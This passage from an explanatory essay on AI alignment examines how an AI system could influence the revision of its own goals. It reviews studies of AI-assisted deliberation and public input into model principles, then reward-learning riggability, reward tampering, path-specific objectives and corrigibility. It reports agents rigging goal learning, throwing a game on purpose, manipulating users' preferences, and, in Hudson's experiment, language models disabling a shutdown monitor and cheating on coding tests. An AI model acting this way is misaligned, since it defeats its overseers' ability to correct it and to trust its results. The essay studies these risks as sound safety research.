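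*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that public deliberation is an unusually legitimate way to change people's opinions. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that the process is fair. Participants hear arguments they would otherwise have missed, and those who change their minds mostly do so for reasons they recognise and endorse. Earlier research found that participants learn from the process and that it can reduce polarisation on complex policies.

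These advantages depend on sources outside the AI system. In the drift model, the independent view h\* limited how far opinion could move. A panel's other members, experts and briefing papers do something similar. If the organisers give one of these roles to the AI, that limit weakens unless someone checks the AI's work.

### Where an AI can shape the outcome

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's developer asks its panel to deliberate about the amendment, which would have the assistant recommend a course of action without being asked. To save money, the developer uses a model at every stage.

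| Stage | What the model does | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Drafts the question | "Offer useful advice early" may win more support than "give personal advice nobody requested" |
| Briefing | Answers members' questions | Members learn the facts and arguments it selects |
| Moderating | Prompts speakers and steers the discussion | The group spends longer on some remarks than on others |
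| Summarising | Condenses what members said | A rare objection disappears, or an odd suggestion looks like a serious option |
| Drafting | Writes the proposal | Members vote on its compromise and never see the alternatives |
| Grading | Scores replies against the adopted text | Its reading of a vague word becomes the rule in practice |

Members can challenge a briefing or summary if they notice something wrong with it. They will find it harder to notice that an option was never drafted, and they may never see the grading.

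### Do conversations with AI resemble deliberation?

Hewitt and colleagues in effect tested the briefing stage by comparing conversations with chatbots to four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They used 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics came from a forum on chatbots that Meta commissioned, such as how human-like chatbots should be and how far they should adapt to each user. A developer might ask a panel very similar questions. The other topics included taxes, voting and energy.

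The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of the topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters were meant to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners, so the conversations were closer to asking a model for help with an issue than to hearing it argue a case. Conversations about the topics averaged ten minutes.

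About 44% of people who discussed their topic said the conversation changed their views. Across proposals, the average changes were positively associated with the average changes in the earlier polls. Associations this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for the chatbot proposals. The people who talked about travel showed no such association, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain the result.

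This is evidence in favour of AI help. If the models had pushed people in arbitrary directions or towards their developers' interests, we would not expect the changes to resemble those of citizens who had heard from competing experts. The association also held within political parties. A likely explanation is that both the polls and the models gave people relevant information, which fits the evidence that AI persuades largely by supplying facts.

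However, a correlation can hide a consistent bias. Suppose deliberation changed average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 on a ten-point scale, while conversations with an AI changed it by +2, +1 and 0. The correlation would be perfect even though the AI had raised support for every proposal by one point more than deliberation did. If all three proposals would give AI systems more freedom, that extra point would matter a great deal to a revision process. Comparing the changes directly would reveal the bias.

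Similar average changes can also come from different processes. The polls brought participants' opinions closer together, whereas opinions became slightly more spread out after conversations with AI. They did not spread significantly more than in the travel group, so this may not be an effect of discussing the topic. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been more likely than opponents in a discussion to tell people what they wanted to hear.

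The polls are an imperfect standard too, because experts chose what went into the briefing materials. An AI could in principle do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the organisers left out, and the benchmark would count its better influence as a divergence from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences individually, especially any that would benefit the model's developer. They also advise against training models to match the polls.

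The standard also becomes outdated. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect the facts about AI to change especially quickly. There will usually be no earlier poll on a new amendment to an AI system's principles. The developer could hold one, but if AI systems briefed the participants, it would not be an independent comparison.

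The six models also had very similar effects on people's opinions. This makes it less likely that one of them has an unusual agenda, but a panel consulting several models may not get several independent opinions. Participants rated the models quite differently, with GPT-5 scoring below the others on most measures, so how much people liked a conversation revealed little about how it had influenced them.

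### Running the discussion and writing it up

The best-known attempt to have AI write up a discussion is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain privately wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system produced a revised version.

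Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This showed that AI can write compromises people accept. But the system chose statements by predicting what people would prefer, so the members' preference mostly shows that it achieved its objective. The members also didn't talk to one another, so they couldn't discover, for instance, that two of them had accepted the same sentence for incompatible reasons.

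*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied AI in live discussions. In groups of three, 879 people helped divide $7,200 among nine real charities. In each of three rounds, members individually split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and then individually split the budget again. Groups that agreed more had more say over the final donations.

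In the first study, with 204 people, every group had an AI facilitator, and the researchers compared three models. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as agreeing too early.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because there was so little disagreement to resolve. After the first round's discussion, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus, and the payment rule encouraged people to agree. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether facilitators help seriously divided groups. The summarising facilitator drew on the same approach as the Habermas Machine, but the experiment was not a replication of it. Parisi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues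 as evidence that AI facilitation may not reliably improve group performance.

The facilitators affected where the money went. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget when the facilitator followed principles, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour the charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators often repeated unusual splits proposed by one member, which made those splits seem more legitimate or gave the group a number to start from. The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more.

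The effect on total donations was modest. If every round had counted equally, the charity would have lost about 1% of the second study's money, or roughly $65. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't chosen the sample size to detect such shifts. There was also no human facilitator for comparison, and a person who repeated the same proposals might have had the same effect. Parisi and colleagues point out that short meetings rarely have professional facilitators because of the cost, so the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is often no facilitator at all.

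This kind of influence would be hard to notice in a revision process because it doesn't show up in the usual measures of success. The groups agreed about as much as before, and the participants preferred having a facilitator, so a developer who measured only agreement and satisfaction would have found no sign that the AI had changed the decision.

Participants often said they liked the facilitators for making sure everyone was heard, but the facilitators did not lead members to share the conversation more equally. In the second study, the three members together sent about 14 messages per round with a facilitator and 15 without one. The first study's most popular facilitators, Gemini and GPT, each wrote around five times as many words as the three members combined. The least popular, Claude Haiku, wrote less than half as much as either, and the members of its groups contributed slightly more.

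Parisi and colleagues also report that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome. That would be troubling, but the evidence is weak. Their published questionnaire has no item about trust. In the second study, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and the average score for feeling heard was 4.5 without one and 4.4 with one. The study supports the narrower claim that people can prefer an AI facilitator, and feel that it includes everyone, while it shifts their decision.

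Developers who trained or chose facilitators based on such preferences could end up rewarding them for making participants feel included, whether or not the discussion had become more inclusive.

### What AI did in three real revisions

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

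Anthropic's researchers then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote popular statements as principles suitable for training. The result overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

No chatbot discussed the principles with participants, and researchers did the editing. AI was mainly involved afterwards, when a model judged replies against the public's principles during training. The exercise therefore kept AI out of most of the stages in the table. It also left out much of what makes deliberation valuable, because Polis users vote on one another's statements but don't talk to each other.

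OpenAI used AI differently when it sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible replies to contentious requests and explain their choices. A model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. OpenAI treated differences between the two rankings as possible reasons to change the document, and adopted some of the resulting proposals.

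Having people rank replies makes the Model Spec easier to test, because most people can judge a reply more easily than an abstract principle. But the model's interpretation of the Spec helped determine what counted as a disagreement. Suppose the Spec permits a behaviour that most people dislike, but the model reads it as forbidding that behaviour. The model's rankings would then match theirs, and nobody would learn that the text needed changing. The participants also gave their views individually, so the exercise was closer to a detailed survey than to deliberation.

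Anthropic produced Claude's constitution of January 2026 without a public vote. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and the acknowledgements list 16 people outside Anthropic who gave detailed feedback, including a bishop and several law professors. Several Claude models commented on drafts. According to Askell and colleagues, the models also supplied first-draft text for the human authors "in many cases".

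Of the three exercises, this one gave AI the largest role in producing the text. First drafts matter because an editor who improves a paragraph may keep its choice of topic and its main distinctions. The human authors were free to rewrite or discard anything, so the models' contribution could still have been minor. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the models contributed because the acknowledgements don't identify the passages that began as model drafts.

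### Does a model's agreement count for anything?

Askell and colleagues want Claude to agree with Anthropic's constitution mostly because they think agreement would be good for Claude and that values imposed without it are more likely to fail under pressure, rather than to prove the document right. They also want to know if Claude disagrees after reflection, and say that Anthropic's approach could change as a result. They currently ask Claude models for feedback and hope to develop more formal methods.

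A model's agreement with a document it was trained on is weak evidence that the document is good, because training aims to produce that agreement. Disagreement can be much more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the document's clauses are flawed, and that the model endorses 99% of the good clauses and 95% of the flawed ones. An endorsement then lowers the chance that a clause is flawed only from 50% to 49%, while an objection raises it to 83%.

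This assumes that the model objects to flawed clauses more often than to good ones. A model with bad values might instead object to a clause because it would help people correct the model. The developer would then have to judge the objection on its merits, which is harder if the model argues better than the people assessing its objection.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for consulting the model anyway. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he observes that Anthropic hasn't specified who must approve changes. He thinks it is much too early to make the document difficult to amend, so he doesn't propose giving anyone a veto. He would like Anthropic to consult both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. He also expects discussion of the constitution to spread through future training data, so later models will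 learn that it has changed.

Asking a model for objections takes little effort, and it may notice a contradiction that the human authors missed. A public record of overruled objections would also let outsiders check whether Anthropic dismisses inconvenient ones. But having to announce each override makes the model harder to overrule, so it gains some influence even without a veto. Its objections may also reflect values it learned from the current text, so it may defend any mistake in that text against correction.

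Mowshowitz has a related fear about Anthropic's plan to give AI systems more autonomy as trust grows. He expects that untrustworthy systems will be able to convince people that they deserve trust. That is a good reason for people to investigate a model's objection rather than count it as a vote.

### Applying the result

Even if a panel decided without using AI, a model could still influence what the decision meant in practice. Joe Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, said that documents like Claude's constitution are more important for creating and grading training data than for instructing a model directly. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material can help train later versions.

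This matters more when a text relies on judgement. Carlsmith explains that Claude's constitution often has the model weigh several considerations rather than follow a strict rule, partly because rigid rules can make a model's behaviour worse. That reason is sensible, but relying on judgement also lets the same words allow a wider range of behaviour, and the grading model helps determine which behaviour in that range training will encourage.

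Suppose the panel rejects the original amendment and agrees on a compromise under which the assistant may offer unrequested advice only when this would "clearly benefit" the user. Panel members, if asked, would say that 20% of a sample of conversations meet this condition. The grading model, an earlier version of an assistant that already gives confident recommendations, grades 40% as meeting it. If training follows those grades, the next assistant will volunteer advice about twice as often as the panel intended, even though the votes and the text have not changed. Users will then have a year to get used to the extra advice before the panel meets again.

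## Can a learning process be made immune to influence by the learner?

An AI system may influence its own revision even if the developer runs panels and surveys carefully. Another approach is to design the learning process so that the system's actions can't change the outcome, or so that the system gains nothing by changing it. Full immunity is possible in principle, but the developer must decide in advance which facts determine the goal, and process-based alignment deliberately leaves much of that open. Weaker designs, which only remove the incentive, keep the process open, but the system can still influence it as a side effect.

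### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the question. The example assumes that reward comes more easily to bankers, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. A child who wants the highest reward therefore has a reason to want the answer "banker", whether or not it is good advice.

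A history h is the record of what the agent did and observed, which here means whom the child asked and what that parent answered. A learning process is a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability for every complete history. The average reward function after a history is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over the reward functions R.

The agent's policy π affects which histories are likely, so the expected conclusion of the learning process is

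Σ P(h | π) × e(h), summed over the histories h.

The process is riggable if this expected conclusion depends on the policy π, and unriggable if the expected conclusion is the same for every policy from any point in the interaction onwards.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires that facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter, determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

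P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ.

The agent's actions affect only the last factor, which describes what the agent has learned about its environment. They can't affect which goal goes with which environment.

The child's learning process can have any of these properties, depending on what the parents would say:

| The parents' answers | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
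|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | banker | doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, because each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". But suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's goal then depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the parents determines it. If the child knows what each would say, it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

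The hypothetical panel's vote is riggable, because whether the amendment passes depends on how the assistant has behaved.

### Needless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example on a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother. A pile of money, worth 10 points to a banker, is one square away in another direction, and so is a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. The agent loses 0.1 points every turn. It learns its goal by walking to a parent, and until then it gives each goal half weight.

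The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it asked her. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
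| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| In agreement, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows how the parents disagree, it already knows what the mother will say. But banking becomes its goal only once she answers, so the agent spends four extra turns getting her answer.

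When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent scores higher by its own measure if it never asks. While its goal is unsettled, it counts half of the money's 10 points, but asking would leave it with a goal under which it can score at most 1. An assistant that behaved this way would steer its developer away from any survey it expected to produce a more demanding target.

When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. In half of these cases he disagrees with the mother, and the agent scores −0.3 on the correct goal because it pursued the wrong one. This happens even though the process is unriggable.

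The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose a default policy of walking to her. If they had chosen the father, the counterfactual agent would have collected the stethoscope when the parents were known to disagree, and taking the money would have been the mistake. The experiment illustrates that a counterfactual agent has no reason to manipulate the learning of its goal, but it can't show that the goal is good.

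### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the goal "white wins" has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps. But losing is far easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the goals and lose on purpose.

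Unriggability prevents an AI from shifting the average goal it learns, but not from matching goals to the wrong circumstances. Suppose an assistant serves two groups of users, one that wants blunt advice and one that wants gentle advice. If the assistant could swap the groups' survey responses, average support for bluntness would stay the same, but each group would get the kind of advice the other wanted.

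Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward has the same best policies under both.

This doesn't make the chess agent's behaviour acceptable, because the equivalent process may involve goals that nobody intended. With the independent parents, when both would say "banker", the constructed version gives the child a goal of one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The averages work out correctly, but neither parent would recognise this goal as their advice.

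Riggable processes can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every goal it might end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point. Asking the father is better by either goal, since the child gets 10 points rather than 9 if the goal is to be a banker, and 1 rather than 0 if the goal is to be a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because her answer sets the goal to banker and leads to 9 points, while the father's answer sets it to doctor and leads to only 1.

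Theorem 7 generalises this by showing that a learning process is riggable exactly when someone could replace its goals, while keeping its structure, so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss as measured by every goal under consideration. An unriggable process never leads to such a loss. The theorem covers goals that a process could have, so it doesn't show that every riggable process wastes reward under the goals its developer chose.

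### Learning from a world without the system

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. If a developer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If someone will write the function in an hour, the agent can write it itself. The remedy is to use the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so won't help it learn what would otherwise have been inside.

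A developer can convert any learning process in this way by picking a default policy, such as leaving the agent off. For each possible environment, the goal then becomes whatever the original process would have concluded under that policy. For the hypothetical panel, the target would be the result of a vote held without the assistant, in which the amendment would get 45 votes and fail.

Nobody can observe that result, so an agent would have to estimate it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can learn to do this if whatever leads people to update its goal works the same way in both worlds. This assumption seems reasonable for a world in which the assistant was off last month, but less so after ten years of widespread use. The imagined panel would then consist of people who had never had such an assistant,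 and a question about when it should volunteer advice might mean little to them. Comparison groups can help with the estimate, but they have practical problems.

The remedy also discards what people learn with the system's help. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose users discover that the assistant gives dangerous advice about dieting, and the panel adopts a principle against it. If the assistant had never been on, nobody would have discovered the fault or proposed the principle, so an agent that strictly followed the counterfactual target would ignore the correction. This is a serious defect for process-based alignment, because one of the main reasons to keep a target open to revision is to correct mistakes that appear only in use.

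A developer could choose a less extreme default, such as a cautious version of the assistant that answers questions but avoids giving opinions. People in the counterfactual world could then discover some faults too. But the immunity would depend on the cautious version having little influence on people, and *Just the Facts* found that even an AI with no persuasive aim shifted people's beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues also describe direct learning, in which the agent assumes that people have a fixed intended goal and treats their feedback as evidence about it. If the agent suspected that its flattery had produced an answer, it could give that answer less weight. But no data reveal the true goal directly, so the designer has to specify how feedback relates to it. If the designer's model leaves out flattery, the agent will treat flattered answers as honest ones. The assumption of a fixed goal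 is also doubtful for people who are still working out what they want an AI system to do.

Neither method controls how an agent gathers evidence. An agent that can't change its goal still benefits from learning that goal sooner, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

### Leaving preferences out of the reward

Making a system unable to influence its own goal also wouldn't stop it from influencing people for other reasons. An assistant whose permanent goal is to get high ratings has no goal-learning process to rig, but it can still raise its ratings by changing what users like.

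Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the system no credit for such changes. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are a typical example. They then draw a causal diagram of the ways in which an action can affect the reward. For the assistant, a simple version has two paths:

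- advice → how well it deals with the user's problem → rating
- advice → the user's tastes → rating

Ordinary training counts both. A path-specific objective cuts the link from advice to tastes when it calculates the reward. If U is the total reward, a the system's action and Z the delicate state, ordinary training maximises

U(a, Z after a)

whereas the path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z after a default action).

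Suppose users currently rate balanced advice at 7 and confident advice at 6, but would rate confident advice at 9 after a year of receiving it. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon favours confident advice. If the developer instead calculates the score with users' tastes fixed at their current state, balanced advice scores higher, at 7 against 6.

The simplest option is to hold tastes at their current state. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest using a rule for how tastes would naturally change or, preferably, simulating how they would develop under a trustworthy default policy. All three are harder in practice than in the example. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because the developer would need people who had received a year of confident advice but whose tastes had developed as if they hadn't. The developer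 also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose instead that users already rate confident advice at 8 and balanced advice at 7. Confident advice is now the better choice even with their tastes held fixed, so the assistant gives it. A year later, their tastes have shifted as much as if the assistant had set out to shift them, even though the path-specific objective gave it no reward for doing so.

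*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raised this problem for an earlier version of the approach, using the example of a system that earns reward from clicks and can influence users' opinions. In Farquhar and colleagues' account of the objection, a system may systematically influence a delicate state without any incentive to do so if that state is statistically related to its reward. For example, the content that most interests a user might also radicalise them. Developers of the earlier approach agreed in a reply that the absence of a control incentive doesn't make something safe from influence.

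*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) therefore introduces a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects of optimal behaviour as well as influence used as a means to reward. Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive also covers such side effects. If confident advice is the only optimal choice and it changes people's tastes, the path-specific objective still creates an influence incentive in their sense.

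Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, where showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, rotating learners between environments, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end, because it made the recommender more accurate and accurate recommendations reinforce existing interests.

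The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable because people encounter influences from many directions. Kalla's finding that eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect offers some support for this. But those influences may not cancel out if a large share of them comes from similar models with similar leanings.

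A path-specific agent also adapts to changes that it had no incentive to cause. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent on an errand finds someone blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. A path-specific agent takes the long way round, but it will use the short route if the person falls in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, and for a robot it usually is, but in a revision process it allows drift to continue. Suppose a year of advice shifts people's tastes as a side effect. If the developer then holds tastes fixed at their new level, the next version starts from the shifted position, just as in the drift model.

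### How much does riggability count against open targets?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers who want an unriggable process must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They don't prove this, but there is a simple argument for it. If people can change the process, its conclusion depends on what they think, and an agent that interacts with them can affect what they think. Process-based alignment depends on people being able to change the process, so it seems to be riggable by design.

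The objection is correct, but a process counts as riggable whether the learner can influence it slightly or control it completely. Suppose a panel has a 30% chance of adopting an amendment if the assistant stays neutral and a 31% chance if it campaigns. That process is riggable, and so is one in which campaigning raises the chance from 5% to 95%. Courts and elections would also be riggable under this definition, since people can address a jury or the voters. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether "almost unriggable" processes might exist that are easier to specify and modify, but they don't define the term. One natural measure would be the largest difference the system could make to the chance of each outcome. On this measure, delays and independent sources of information could make a process much less riggable while leaving it open to the system's input.

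A learning process that can be rigged also doesn't have to reward rigging. The child wants to hear "banker" because its score depends on whichever goal it ends up with. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that judges its plans by its current goal and plans as though that goal will never change. Under certain assumptions, including that its goal affects the world only through its actions, this agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to its goal. People can still revise the goal, and the result may depend on the agent's actions, but the agent has no reason to aim for any particular result.

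Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. But an agent that loses reward by refusing updates may prevent people from sending them, and one that gets a large reward for accepting updates may provoke people into sending them. Hudson's method therefore lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. It scores every action as though the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus if the agent accepts.

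In an invented example, suppose an agent scores 10 for going straight to a target and refusing any shutdown request, but 9 for disabling the shutdown signal first, because that takes a detour. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, while disabling the signal scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and lets people stop it.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% of the time under the transformed one. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, so a system can accept correction without otherwise behaving well. Hudson has not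 yet tested training language models on such a goal.

These methods weaken the argument from riggability, because a process can stay open without the system gaining from a particular revision. They don't protect the content of the revision from the system's influence. An assistant with Hudson's transformed goal would accept the panel's amendment even if 15 of the votes were a side effect of its own advice. If its original goal was to get high ratings, it would still have a reason to change users' tastes, since that raises ratings whether or not anyone updates the goal. A developer would also need something like a path-specific objective. Hudson adds that whoever controls the update channel could replace a broadly beneficial goal with one that serves private interests.

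Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent an uninfluenceable learning process and no incentive to cause or prevent changes to that process, just as it has no incentive to cause or prevent changes to its current goal. People could then replace the process if it started to ignore corrections they considered important. For the hypothetical assistant, this might mean basing each year's target on an estimate of how the panel would have voted without the assistant, while leaving the developer free to abandon that rule.

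The people who decide whether to keep the rule also use the assistant, so their decision is riggable too. A developer could make the rule harder to change than the target, for example by requiring two votes several years apart. Temporary influence would be less likely to decide the outcome, but a rule that wrongly ignored the warning about dieting advice would stay in force for several years.

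## Which changes in human values should count when goals are revised?

A developer who bases each target on how people would have voted without the assistant ignores every change of mind the assistant caused, whether through a good lesson or a deception. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the main purpose of an AI system, as with tutors and therapy chatbots. A therapy chatbot that changed none of its users would have failed. Good arguments change people too, for instance by showing them that an opinion rests on a false belief.

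Knowing what caused a change in someone's values doesn't settle whether it should count. Ashton and Franklin (2022) observe in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that some users welcome the shifts in taste that a recommender causes. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A developer who agrees needs some way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

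### A change of mind about animal farming

Ruth, an invented user of the hypothetical assistant, has always eaten meat and thinks farming animals for food is fine. After a news report about a pig farm, she asks the assistant how farms usually treat pigs. They return to the subject many times over eight months, and by the end she thinks farming animals for food is wrong. She then joins the panel, which is voting on whether the assistant should suggest meat-free recipes by default. She votes yes, though she would have voted no eight months earlier.

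Asking whether her new view is correct doesn't help the developer, because the panel exists to handle questions people disagree about. Ammann looks instead at how a change came about. She takes "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes institutional procedures. She proposes self-determination as the criterion, meaning that the person takes an active part in the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he loves it meets this criterion. A woman who loves jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her does not. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept showing videos about it falls somewhere in between.

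By this criterion, Ruth's change looks legitimate if she kept raising the subject herself, felt free to drop it, and read other things in between. It looks more like the recommender case if the assistant mentioned pigs whenever she asked for a dinner recipe. Someone reading the chat log could tell which of these happened, but would find it harder to tell what the assistant left out. Omissions matter because Ruth can't steer a conversation towards an argument she has never heard of. Self-determination may also be too strict a criterion. Becoming a parent changes people's values, and nobody can stop halfway, but few would call the new values illegitimate. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and wants to test it on cases from parenting and education.

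Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) would also ask what Ruth wanted for herself. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, they separate meta-preferences, which are about what a person's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how those preferences form.

Suppose Ruth used to enjoy bacon but wished she didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. In that case, the assistant helped her become more like the person she wanted to be. But if she came from a farming family and was glad she enjoyed bacon, the same conversations changed her in a way she hadn't wanted.

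She might be happy to have given up meat but angry about the method if she discovered that the assistant had chosen the most upsetting photographs it could find. Franklin and colleagues hold that a good result doesn't always justify the way it came about. They cite Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so mild guilt about bacon wouldn't justify a campaign against eating it.

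Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent. If a system could predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it could tell them beforehand and let them decline, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This would be awkward with Ruth, because an assistant that asks whether she wants to hear something that will probably put her off meat has already told her there is something to hear. She also can't evaluate reasons she hasn't heard, so she can consent to the conversation more easily than to its result.

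These tests rely on Ruth's original preferences, or on her original wishes about them, but those may have been distorted too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that such preferences are a poor standard for judging a social arrangement, because the arrangement may have helped to produce them.

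Ruth may have decided there was nothing wrong with meat because she grew up in a place where she couldn't easily avoid it. Her old view would then be the adaptive one, and the conversations may have freed her from it. Alternatively, the assistant may have been so bad at finding meat recipes that she gave up and decided she didn't want meat anyway. One way to check is to restore the missing option, in this case good meat recipes. If she returns to bacon as soon as the recipes improve, her new view was probably an adaptation to the bad ones. Better recipes shouldn't change her view if it came from what she learned about pigs.

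Elster's idea covers a kind of influence that an auditor looking for persuasion would miss. The Overcooked robot changes its partner's preferences by limiting what the partner can do, without making any argument. It blocks the plates until the partner comes to enjoy carrying onions.

The same idea casts doubt on the no-AI baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. But all preferences adapt to circumstances to some extent, and someone who gives up an impossible ambition and learns to enjoy another may be acting sensibly. So the fact that a preference is adaptive is a reason to investigate it but not enough reason to ignore it.

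The tests can also conflict. Ruth might have controlled every conversation and still ended up with a view she originally hoped never to hold. To apply any of these tests, the developer would need to know far more about her history than a ballot shows.

### Five objectives that try to handle change

A developer might prefer to build a general rule into the system's training objective. Scoring by a person's current, initial or final preferences goes wrong in cases such as Bob's and Derek's, so Carroll and colleagues also examine five alternatives.

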